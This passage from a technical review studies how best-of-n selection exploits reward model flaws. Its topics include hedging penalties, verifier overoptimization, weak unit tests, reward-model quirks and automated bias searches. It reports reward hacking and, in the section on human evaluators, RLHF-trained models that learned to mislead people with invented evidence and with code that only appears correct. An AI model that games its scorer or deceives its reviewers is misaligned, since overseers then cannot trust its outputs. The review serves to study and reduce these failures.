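| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 46% | 27.1 |

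The four newer models penalize hedging more than DeBERTa does, although they are much better at recognizing correct answers. Three of the five models ranked a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong answer more often than above it.

The preference for directness also hardly depends on whether the reward model can recognize the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the right answer 100 percent of the time, both on the mathematics questions it ranked correctly and on those it ranked incorrectly. This is the same model whose preferred confidence ratings tracked correctness best, so a test of one kind of confident wording may not predict the result for another.

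These comparisons probably overstate the harm in a real sample pool. If the base policy hedges mostly when it is wrong, selecting against hedges could raise accuracy. The risk is greater when a question is hard and an honest answer should sound uncertain. Measuring how often the selected answer hedges at each n, separately for correct and wrong answers, would show which effect is larger.

### Scorers that favor caution

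The one clear exception in the table is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. It scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the direct version 63 percent of the time. For right answers, it scored the direct version higher 85 percent of the time when it had ranked the question correctly, but only 24 percent when it had not. That is close to what a good scorer should do. On GSM8K, however, it favored the direct version more than 99 percent of the time in both cases, so it does not favor hedging in general.

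A reward model can also learn to favor caution. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on examples that paired good responses with high confidence ratings and bad responses with low ones. The resulting models gave a bad response a higher score when its confidence rating was low than when it was high.

A reward model can favor direct statements without favoring specific ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models prefer vague answers more often than people do. A vague answer can still sound confident, so best-of-n could remove hedges and make answers less informative at the same time.

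### Accuracy under a learned verifier

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers can measure how often the selected response is wrong. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and found an early example of overoptimization on it. They trained a model, called a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, using 100 sampled solutions to each training problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed.

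With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the pool grew to about 400 solutions, then fell. The researchers suggested that large pools eventually contain "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier." Still, selecting from 100 solutions improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Suppose 10 percent of solutions are correct, 89 percent have a mistake that the scorer detects, and 1 percent have a mistake that it misses. Solutions with a detected mistake score lowest. Those with a missed mistake score slightly above the correct ones, perhaps because they are neater or sound more confident.

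| Type of solution selected | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 33% | 70% | 53% | 0% |
| Mistake that the scorer notices | 89% | 63% | 15% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Mistake that the scorer misses | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 100% |

Accuracy peaks and then collapses, as in the tail competition described earlier, but the errors change well before the peak. At n = 1, about one wrong answer in 90 has a mistake that the scorer misses. By n = 16, when accuracy is seven times higher, about half of wrong answers do, because selection filters out the mistakes that the scorer can detect.

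The collapse depends on the flawed solutions scoring higher than the correct ones. If both had the same average score and spread, accuracy would level off at 91 percent, and the scorer would still miss nearly all of the remaining errors.

### Newer reward models and larger pools

Yano and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether this decline still happens. They scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The table gives accuracy for all pairs and for the subset in which they identified reward hacking, defined here as an eventual decline in accuracy as n grows.

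| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 1,024 | All, n = 8,192 | Subset, n = 32 | Subset, n = 1,024 | Subset, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 32.6% | 36.1% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | 33.1% | 36.5% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 33.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 31.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

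Using 256 times as many samples added only 3 to 6 percentage points to overall accuracy. Even so, these reward models seem more robust than the 2021 verifier, which was trained on only 7,500 problems. In the subset, accuracy changed little up to n = 1,024 and then fell sharply.

The fall in the subset may partly reflect chance. The simulated pools at n = 8,192 came from 10,000 stored responses, so the same top-scoring response won most of the time, and accuracy on a given problem depended largely on whether that response was correct. A subset of problems chosen because accuracy declined will include some where a wrong response scored highest by chance. Still, an average that rises by a few points can hide problems on which a larger pool makes the answer worse.

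### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, are another imperfect scorer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs for two sets of short tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers kept sampling until a program passed the original tests, then ran it on a much larger set of hidden tests.

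Some programs passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. In a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, one program converted decimals to integers, and the error went undetected because the original tests contained only integers. Another program failed on an empty list, and another was too slow for large inputs. These programs followed requested style rules, such as naming conventions, less often than correct ones did.

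Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single task. If the program returned is a random one among those that pass, then

P(correct) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

s is the probability that a sampled program passes the tests, and a is the probability that it passes and is correct. The part in parentheses is the chance that at least one of n programs passes. The share of passing programs that are correct is a/s. As n grows, accuracy rises and levels off at a/s.

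Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model solves a task half the time, accuracy can reach 95 percent. If it solves the task 5 percent of the time, accuracy is 33 percent at n = 10 and never exceeds 51 percent. This is why Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples. The effect came mainly from tasks with poor tests.

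With pass/fail tests, a larger pool does not lower accuracy, but it can still do harm when returning a wrong program is worse than returning nothing. Suppose a correct program scores 1, a wrong one scores −4, and returning nothing scores 0. Returning a program is then worthwhile only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be correct. Easy tasks usually produce a passing program within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where more of the passing programs are wrong. With these scores, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the analysis, and with a large enough penalty for wrong programs, it was zero.

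Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result for weaker and stronger models. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. But the limit on accuracy depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the strong model solved 90 percent of tasks and the weak one 10 percent, about 3 percent of the strong model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12 percent of the weak model's. A stronger model can therefore make fewer errors, even if each one is harder to catch.

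### Asking several judges

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analyzed 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. A third of them were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of making one call, raised the acceptance rate from 51 to 53 percent for wrong answers and from 93 to 96 percent for correct ones, and accuracy hardly changed.

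The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using nine judge calls instead of one raised accuracy there by 1.2 percentage points with 4 sampled answers and by 4.8 points with 64. Larger pools benefited more from better checking, probably because they are more likely to contain a convincing error.

### Do people miss these errors too?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, so the study concerns reinforcement learning, not best-of-n. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program.

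For the questions, the reward came from either a model trained on judgments of such arguments or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
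|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The last column covers only cases where the models were wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the increase. After training, the models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and partly incorrect ones could pass all the tests the evaluators wrote.

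The models were small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward was also deliberately weak, although it was a realistic stand-in for human checking. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward correlated with their verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63).

There seems to be no equivalent experiment with best-of-n. The closest is the earlier test of persuasive responses to misconceptions, but it did not compare different values of n. If the scorer and the reviewer miss similar mistakes, best-of-n would probably mislead people for the same reason, but only to the extent that the pool already contains convincing errors. A direct test would show evaluators wrong answers selected at several values of n and measure how many they accept.

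### Exact checkers

A proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof, avoids this problem because it accepts only valid proofs. As long as the formal statement matches the intended problem, a larger pool can only help. If a fraction p of samples are correct and the checker accepts a fraction τ of those, the chance of returning a correct proof is

1 − (1 − τp)ⁿ

If p = 1 percent and the checker rejects half of all correct proofs, for instance because it runs out of time, the chance of success at n = 1,000 is still 99 percent. Drawing more samples makes up for rejected correct answers, but a checker that accepts wrong answers limits the success rate however many samples are drawn.

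Even a very small rate of false acceptances can matter in a large pool. Iyengar proves that the loss in accuracy, compared with a checker that accepts no wrong answers, is at most n times the average probability of accepting a wrong answer. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the loss is at most 0.1 percentage points at n = 10 and at most 10 points at n = 1,000.

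## Traits peculiar to one reward model

Most reward models share some biases. They score direct answers above hedged ones, for example, and six of the seven scorers in the formatting tests favored bold text. A reward model can also have quirks, which are preferences that few or no other reward models share. A larger sample pool brings out more of these quirks because it contains more unusual responses, and a quirk affects the result if it gives just one of them the highest score.

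### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much a reward model's choices depend on chance. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and which part of the pretraining text each one saw. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same data with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

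The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point both for summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogue. They differed more when the researchers used each one for best-of-n and had the others score its choices. The table shows average scores for summaries selected by the largest models, which have 3 billion parameters.

| n | Score from the model that selected | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with other pretraining seeds | Models with different pretraining seeds agree on the winner |
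|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 78% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 26% |

The selected summaries scored highest under the reward model that selected them and lowest under reward models with other pretraining seeds. This gap persisted in larger models. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds selected different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, at every model size and in both tasks.

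A larger pool has more responses of nearly equal quality near the top, so two good scorers can easily choose different winners. The falling agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that error is growing, and the scores are more informative.

### How quirks grow with the pool

The gap between the selecting model's score and the score from models with other pretraining seeds grew from 0.15 at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64, roughly in proportion to the total gain. At every n tested, the other models' scores rose about 76 percent as much as the selecting model's.

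This is what we would expect if the scores are Gaussian with equal spread. The share then equals ρ, the within-prompt correlation between the two models' scores. The same correlation predicts how often two models choose the same one of two responses:

P(same choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.76 this gives 77 percent, and the measured rate was 78 percent. Selection therefore raised the common and peculiar parts of the score in a fixed proportion. In dialogue and with smaller models, the share was between 74 and 84 percent and fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points over the range of n, so the peculiar part may have grown slightly faster than the common part in those cases.

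Pools of 64 reveal little about rare quirks, which could matter much more in larger pools. Suppose a reward model has 200 quirks, each triggered by one response in 10,000, and no response triggers more than one. A pool of 64 has only a 0.6 percent chance of triggering any particular quirk, but about a 73 percent chance of triggering at least one of the 200. The chance of triggering at least one is 8 percent at n = 4 and nearly 100 percent at n = 1,000.

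If every quirk raised the score enough to win, almost all responses selected at n = 1,000 would have one, but each quirk would appear in only about 0.5 percent of them. Someone tracking a single quirk would notice almost nothing, even though nearly every response was selected because of a quirk.

### What averaging removes

Averaging several reward models' scores should cancel out the quirks of any single model, since a response that exploits one model's error may get an ordinary score from the others. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five, using a larger reward model to compare each best-of-64 summary with an ordinary one from the base policy. The larger model scored the selected summary higher 85.3 percent of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model made the selection, 87.3 percent with the average of five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90.0 percent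 with the average of five that had different pretraining seeds.

The correlations suggest why different pretraining seeds help. In the Gaussian model, about 24 percent of the variance in one reward model's score is not common to all the reward models. Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds reduces this share to about 6 percent. Averaging five with the same pretraining seed, which have a correlation of about 0.89, reduces it only to about 17 percent, because quirks from their shared pretraining do not cancel.

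The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the scorers, so it may have shared some of their errors. PaLM 2, a separate AI judge not trained on that data, also rated the averages above single models in both tasks. Its preference for different pretraining seeds was statistically significant only for summaries.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning on the average of several reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward as the number of models grows, if their errors average out to zero. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share, so the harm from those errors persists.

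Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in policies trained with reinforcement learning. When policies were trained for helpfulness on the average of five scorers, about half of their dialogue responses were lists, compared with only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Three of the five scorers produced the same effect when used alone, so an average can inherit a preference that is not equally strong in every member. Averaging also did not prevent the changes in summary length described earlier.

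Best-of-n with the same scorers would probably favor the same traits less strongly, but the researchers did not measure this. They suggest that reward models make similar guesses about responses far from their training data. Agreement among scorers is therefore weak evidence that an unusual response is good.

### An automated search for biases

Testing for a bias normally requires someone to suspect it first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, developed a search that generates its own suspicions. They count a trait as a bias if adding it to a response raises the reward model's score on average, while an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it. The search covers 20 topics, such as conspiracy theories and ideas for TikTok videos, and proceeds as follows:

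1. Six language models answer prompts on a topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores reversed, so that the best-scoring ones look worst. It suggests traits that these answers have in common. Reversing the scores steers it towards undesirable traits.
3. A rewriting model adds each trait to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge compare the versions with and without the trait.
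4. The program keeps the traits that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model proposes four variations of each, and the program tests those too. Over several rounds, it tests 320 traits per topic.
5. Rewriting models from three companies repeat the test on new prompts. The researchers discard traits that fail, as well as duplicates and traits that people would not mind.

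Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B (called Skywork-Llama-8B in the tests of length and confidence), which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They found 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 topics, and 10 of these passed a final test on unseen prompts.

The most surprising finding was that the reward model scored answers higher when they had triple spaces between words. The search found this by accident, after a typing error in one sampled answer led to the suggestion "minor spelling or typographical errors". That trait lowered the reward, but two rounds later a variation, "extra spacing between words", raised it by 0.91. Triple spacing raised it by 0.41, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3 percent of the time. The effect appeared in most conversational topics that called for plain text.

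The other main finding is that the reward model favors invented facts. When users asked about events that never happened, the search suggested that the model gave higher rewards to responses with brief, unsourced quotations from officials. In a follow-up test of a broader trait, adding false but plausible details about the event raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93 percent preference on the Bradley-Terry scale. The judge preferred the invented details only 16 percent of the time. This is a more serious problem than spacing because a reader may not notice it.

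### How much the search can miss

To check whether the search overlooks biases, Wang and colleagues added a bonus to a reward model's score for responses with a chosen trait, such as section headers, lists or an opening like "Sure". They also added random noise to hide the effect. The suggestion step often proposed the chosen trait even when the noise was much larger than the bonus.

The method worked best when many sampled answers had the trait and many lacked it, and worse when the trait was very rare or very common. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. The weakness on rare traits matters for best-of-n because the traits that only a large pool reaches are rare. Testing variations can help, as the spacing example shows. With the same total number of suggestions, a search with several rounds found more and stronger biases than one with a single round, although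 the researchers ran each version only once.

A bias found by rewriting answers may also never affect selection. None of the ordinary sampled answers had triple spaces, so a pool of normal size would almost never contain an answer with them. Unsourced quotations from officials appeared in 1.6 percent of sampled answers to questions about invented events. At that rate, 6 percent of pools would contain such an answer at n = 4, and 64 percent would at n = 64. Calculating these chances helps decide which biases deserve attention first.

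The experiments covered only the Skywork-V2 family, so we don't know which of these biases are specific to it and which are common to other reward models. It is also debatable whether some of them are biases. One candidate was suggesting that a conspiracy believer see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress, which some readers would consider good advice.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) derives explanations from pairs of scored responses. Applied to 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six possible biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model to find responses that expose that model's own errors.

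### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Researchers can test every possible response when answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

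Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave extremely low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses of the training data.

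For this question, eight of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more common English words. Part of the effect arises because positive words tend to be common. The effect remained in five models after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models underlying the reward models. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which is consistent with the same preferences. Before any preference training, the original Llama and Gemma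 models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

The researchers then trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on the same comparisons. The difference between them narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through. Mostly removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that much data did not close the gap between either model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Two existing reward models still differed strongly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method preserves more of the original language model.

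These preferences are shared within a model family but differ between families. Averaging several Llama-based scorers would therefore not remove them, just as averaging models with the same pretraining seed did not remove that seed's quirks. One-word answers are a limited test. A search for high-scoring longer answers found similar patterns, but neither study measured whether best-of-n selects different values in ordinary responses.

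### Familiar writing styles and readable rubrics

Reward models may also favor text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses written by a variety of models and calculated how likely each was under ten language models. They then checked whether responses that were unusually likely under one of the ten, relative to the other nine, received higher or lower rewards. For each of five reward models, the correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models.

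These correlations probably overstate the effect on best-of-n. They are pooled across prompts, and pooled correlations for length were much larger than within-prompt ones. All the responses in a sample pool also come from one base policy, so their styles vary less than those of responses from many different models.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for turning a reward model's preferences into written grading criteria. A language model proposes a rubric, and an AI judge uses it to compare pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write rubrics that lead the judge to the same verdicts as the reward model.

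One reward model was trained on the preferences of ordinary users and another on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first valued concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies" and described a preference for confirming the user's premise in a confident tone. The rubric for the second penalized invented details and long menus of options. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so their tastes do not fully explain the contrast.

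Verdicts based on the ordinary-user rubrics matched the reward model's on about 76 percent of new pairs. A rubric summarizes the main preferences, but rare quirks could easily explain some of the mismatches in the other 24 percent. The training gives little incentive to describe a trait that affects few comparisons.

### What can be predicted before sampling

A developer can expect a new reward model to have many of the common biases. It will probably favor bold text and direct statements, and on some prompts it will favor agreement with the user. The developer can easily check for each bias by scoring pairs of responses that differ only in that trait. These checks are necessary because common biases can change as training methods do. Many newer reward models, for example, penalize padding that older ones rewarded. The underlying language model also gives some clues about a reward model's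 preferences.

Quirks are much harder to anticipate. An automated search can find some of them in advance, but the surest way to find those that affect the output is to read responses selected at the n in use, alongside random responses from the same base policy. If 1 percent of selected responses have a particular quirk, a sample of 300 will include at least one example 95 percent of the time. A reader may still not recognize it, especially if it is an invented fact.

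Comparing scores with a second reward model, preferably one built on a different language model, can narrow the search for these traits. The responses most worth reading are those that the selecting model scored far higher than the second model did. This comparison won't reveal errors that the two models share, so it works best alongside tests for the common biases.

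## Which traits grow fastest

Which trait grows fastest depends on the reward model and on n. Among traits that come in degrees, such as length, the one most strongly correlated with reward within each prompt gains the most, and this tends to stay true as n grows. Among yes-or-no traits, the order changes with n because common traits gain most in small pools and rare ones in large pools. The published data are too limited for a firm ranking, but they don't support the common claim that length always grows first.

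### One curve for all traits that come in degrees

Suppose that a trait and the reward are jointly normal among the base policy's responses to a prompt. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average amount of the trait changes in a straight line with reward. Best-of-n shifts the average amount of the trait by

ρ · σ · m(n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the trait and the reward among responses to the same prompt, σ is the trait's standard deviation among those responses, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

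The winner's reward is on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, and each standard deviation of reward comes with ρσ more of the trait, so the winner has on average m(n)ρσ more of the trait than the average sample. The covariance identity of Shapira and colleagues gives the same result when the trait and the reward are jointly normal.

As an example, take a correlation of 0.4 between length and reward, and a standard deviation of 100 tokens in length.

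| n | m(n) | Added length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 71 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 154 |

Most of the growth comes early. The first 10 samples add about 62 tokens, going from 10 to 100 adds 39, from 100 to 1,000 adds 29, and from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 24. Reward follows the same curve because its correlation with itself is 1. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* also notes diminishing returns for reward.

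For every n in the table, m(n) is also about 1.3d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, as in the formula of Gao and colleagues. A trait therefore grows almost linearly with d, even after the gold reward has started to fall.

Because m(n) is the same for every trait, jointly normal traits can grow by different amounts, but the ratio between their gains stays the same as n increases. If length gains twice as many standard deviations as the number of headings at n = 4, it also gains twice as many at n = 10,000.

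We can compare traits measured in different units by dividing by σ, which leaves a shift of ρ · m(n) standard deviations. A reader may still notice one trait more than another with the same correlation if its σ is larger. In the example, length grows by 94 tokens at n = 64, but it would grow by only 9 if σ were 10 tokens.

Real traits can deviate from this curve. Response lengths often have a skewed distribution, and a trait may correlate less with reward among the highest-ranked responses. In the AlpacaEval experiment described earlier, selected responses did not get longer between n = 8 and n = 64, although the formula predicts a 65 percent larger shift in length at n = 64 than at n = 8.

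### Traits that a response either has or lacks

The formula doesn't account for the two limits on yes-or-no traits described earlier: a share can't exceed 100 percent, and selection can only return a trait the pool contains. If a share p of responses has a trait, the trait's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.3 for a trait found in 90 percent of responses. With a correlation of 0.4, the formula predicts that 118 percent of selected responses will have that trait at n = 64.

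The next table shows the most such traits can grow, which happens when every response with the trait outscores every response without it. The share of selected responses with the trait then equals the chance that the pool contains at least one such response.

| Share in the base policy | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
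| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 63% |

The fastest-growing trait changes as n grows. Up to n = 4, the trait that starts at 50 percent gains the most, 44 percentage points. From n = 4 to n = 16, the 10 percent trait gains the most, 47 points, while the 50 percent trait has almost no room left to grow. From n = 16 to n = 64, the 1 percent trait gains the most, and the two rarest traits do so in larger pools. As a rule of thumb, a trait with starting rate p is likely to appear once the pool reaches about 1/p responses, when the chance of at least one example is about 63 percent.

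Most real preferences are weaker, so the shares would be lower, but the limits still apply.

Correlation is also a poor guide to rare traits. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a trait that puts its score five standard deviations above the average. The correlation between the trait and the reward is only about 0.05, because almost no responses have the trait. At n = 10,000, the formula gives a 0.2 percent chance that the selected response has it. The true figure is 63 percent, because a response with the trait has the highest score in almost any pool that contains one. Ranking traits by correlation would put this one near the bottom, even though most selected responses would have it once the pool was large enough.

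### Why pooled correlations mislead

The ρ in the formula is the correlation across samples for the same prompt. A correlation pooled over many prompts, like some reported for length, can have the opposite sign.

Suppose a factual question has answers of 20, 40 and 60 words that score 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. An essay prompt has answers of 400, 500 and 600 words that score 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9. Across all six answers, the correlation between length and score is 0.94. Within each prompt it is −1, so best-of-3 returns the shortest answer both times.

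If each prompt has the same number of responses, the pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between prompt averages

Only the first part affects selection. The second part may not even be meaningful, since scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that the pooled correlation between reward and length can fall without the within-prompt correlation falling. They applied a published correction to the five reward models from the length tests. The correction estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend from the scores. On responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, while that of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

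The change was largest for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, whose within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23. According to the formula, its best-of-64 winners would go from 0.2 standard deviations longer than average to 0.5 standard deviations shorter. Someone who checked only the pooled correlation would expect length to have almost no effect.

This probably happened because much of the pooled trend came from differences between prompts, so subtracting it penalized length too heavily within each prompt. On GSM8K, the same correction left all five models with a positive within-prompt correlation, so the error can go in either direction.

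Averaging within-prompt correlations can also give misleading predictions. Suppose half the prompts have a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 200 tokens, and the other half have a correlation of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 20 tokens. Multiplying the average correlation by the average standard deviation predicts 26 extra tokens at n = 64. Applying the formula to each prompt and then averaging the results gives 68.

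### Traits measured in the same run

The best way to rank traits is to measure them all on the same selected responses. Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists in the best-of-n run described earlier, which used a reward model biased toward both. By n = 256, bold text had gained 9.1 percentage points and lists had gained 7.3. Even with 2,000 prompts, this 1.8-point gap could be due to chance.

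The training data for that reward model contained twice as many pairs favoring lists as bold text. The researchers chose this ratio because the preference for bold text tended to dominate when the numbers were equal. Bold text may therefore be easier for a reward model to learn to favor, and it might have outpaced lists more clearly with equal numbers of pairs.

When Sharma and colleagues ran best-of-n selection with the Claude 2 reward model, one of the three forms of sycophancy rose and the other two fell, so sycophancy as a whole has no single place in a ranking of traits by growth.

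Such comparisons are rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported how a stated set of other traits changed in the optimized model's responses. Lamparth's team recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

### An estimate for five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested length, hedging and agreement with the user in the same five reward models, which allows a rough comparison. The length correlations come from ordinary pools of 64 responses, but the hedging and agreement results come from constructed pairs, which overstate a trait's influence in a real pool.

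The bold-text run suggests how large a discount to apply. If a random response with bold text beat a random one without it 83 percent of the time, as in the matched pairs, the two groups' average scores would differ by about 1.35 standard deviations, and nearly every response selected at n = 256 would contain bold text. The difference estimated earlier from the actual growth was 0.13 standard deviations, about a tenth as large. The same calculation for lists also gives about a tenth.

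The table below shows the estimated share of selected responses with each trait at n = 64, with this tenfold discount applied to the results for hedging and agreement. The estimates assume that half of the base policy's responses to every prompt have the trait. "Long" means longer than the median response to the prompt, and "direct" means without a hedge.

| Reward model | Long | Direct | Agrees with a wrong suggestion |
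|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 65% | 54% | 53% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 58% | 63% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 56% | 59% | 44% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 44% | 55% | 52% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62% | 63% | 46% |

In this estimate, length grows more than the other traits with DeBERTa, the oldest model. Directness grows most with three of the four newer models, and about as much as length with the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B. Agreement with a wrong suggestion changes little with most models and falls with all three Skywork models, but these are averages, so it could still rise on some prompts.

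Whether length or directness grows more depends heavily on the discount. If the discount were twentyfold instead of tenfold, length would grow more with all three Skywork models. The tenfold figure comes from two formatting traits and a single reward model, so it could easily be off by a factor of two for hedging.

The starting share of 50 percent was also chosen for convenience. If 90 percent of responses were already direct, the gain in percentage points would be about a third as large. The hedging and agreement tests used short answers to factual questions, while the length correlations come from open-ended prompts. The estimate doesn't cover much larger pools, where responses that none of these tests included could win.

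### Traits that grow or shrink together

Selection for length can produce more lists even if the reward model ignores lists. In the jointly normal case, if the number of list items has a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 with length, that number rises by half as many standard deviations as length does.

Selection for one trait can also offset selection for another. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A reward model that favored longer responses would therefore tend to select against endorsement, which could partly cancel a preference for agreement. However, each response to a post came from a different model, and the relationship might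 differ among many samples from one model.

Removing hedges has a similar side effect because it slightly shortens the response. A reward model that favors both long and direct responses may select ones that replace the hedges with other text. This is one reason to measure several traits in the same pool instead of adding up separate estimates.

### Does length grow first?

"Length grows first" can mean that length starts to grow at a smaller n than other traits, or that it grows more at any given n. Under the jointly normal model, the first meaning is false for traits that come in degrees, because they all follow the same curve. Length starts to grow earlier than rare yes-or-no traits, because nearly every pool contains responses of different lengths. But common formatting, such as bold text, is also available in the smallest pools.

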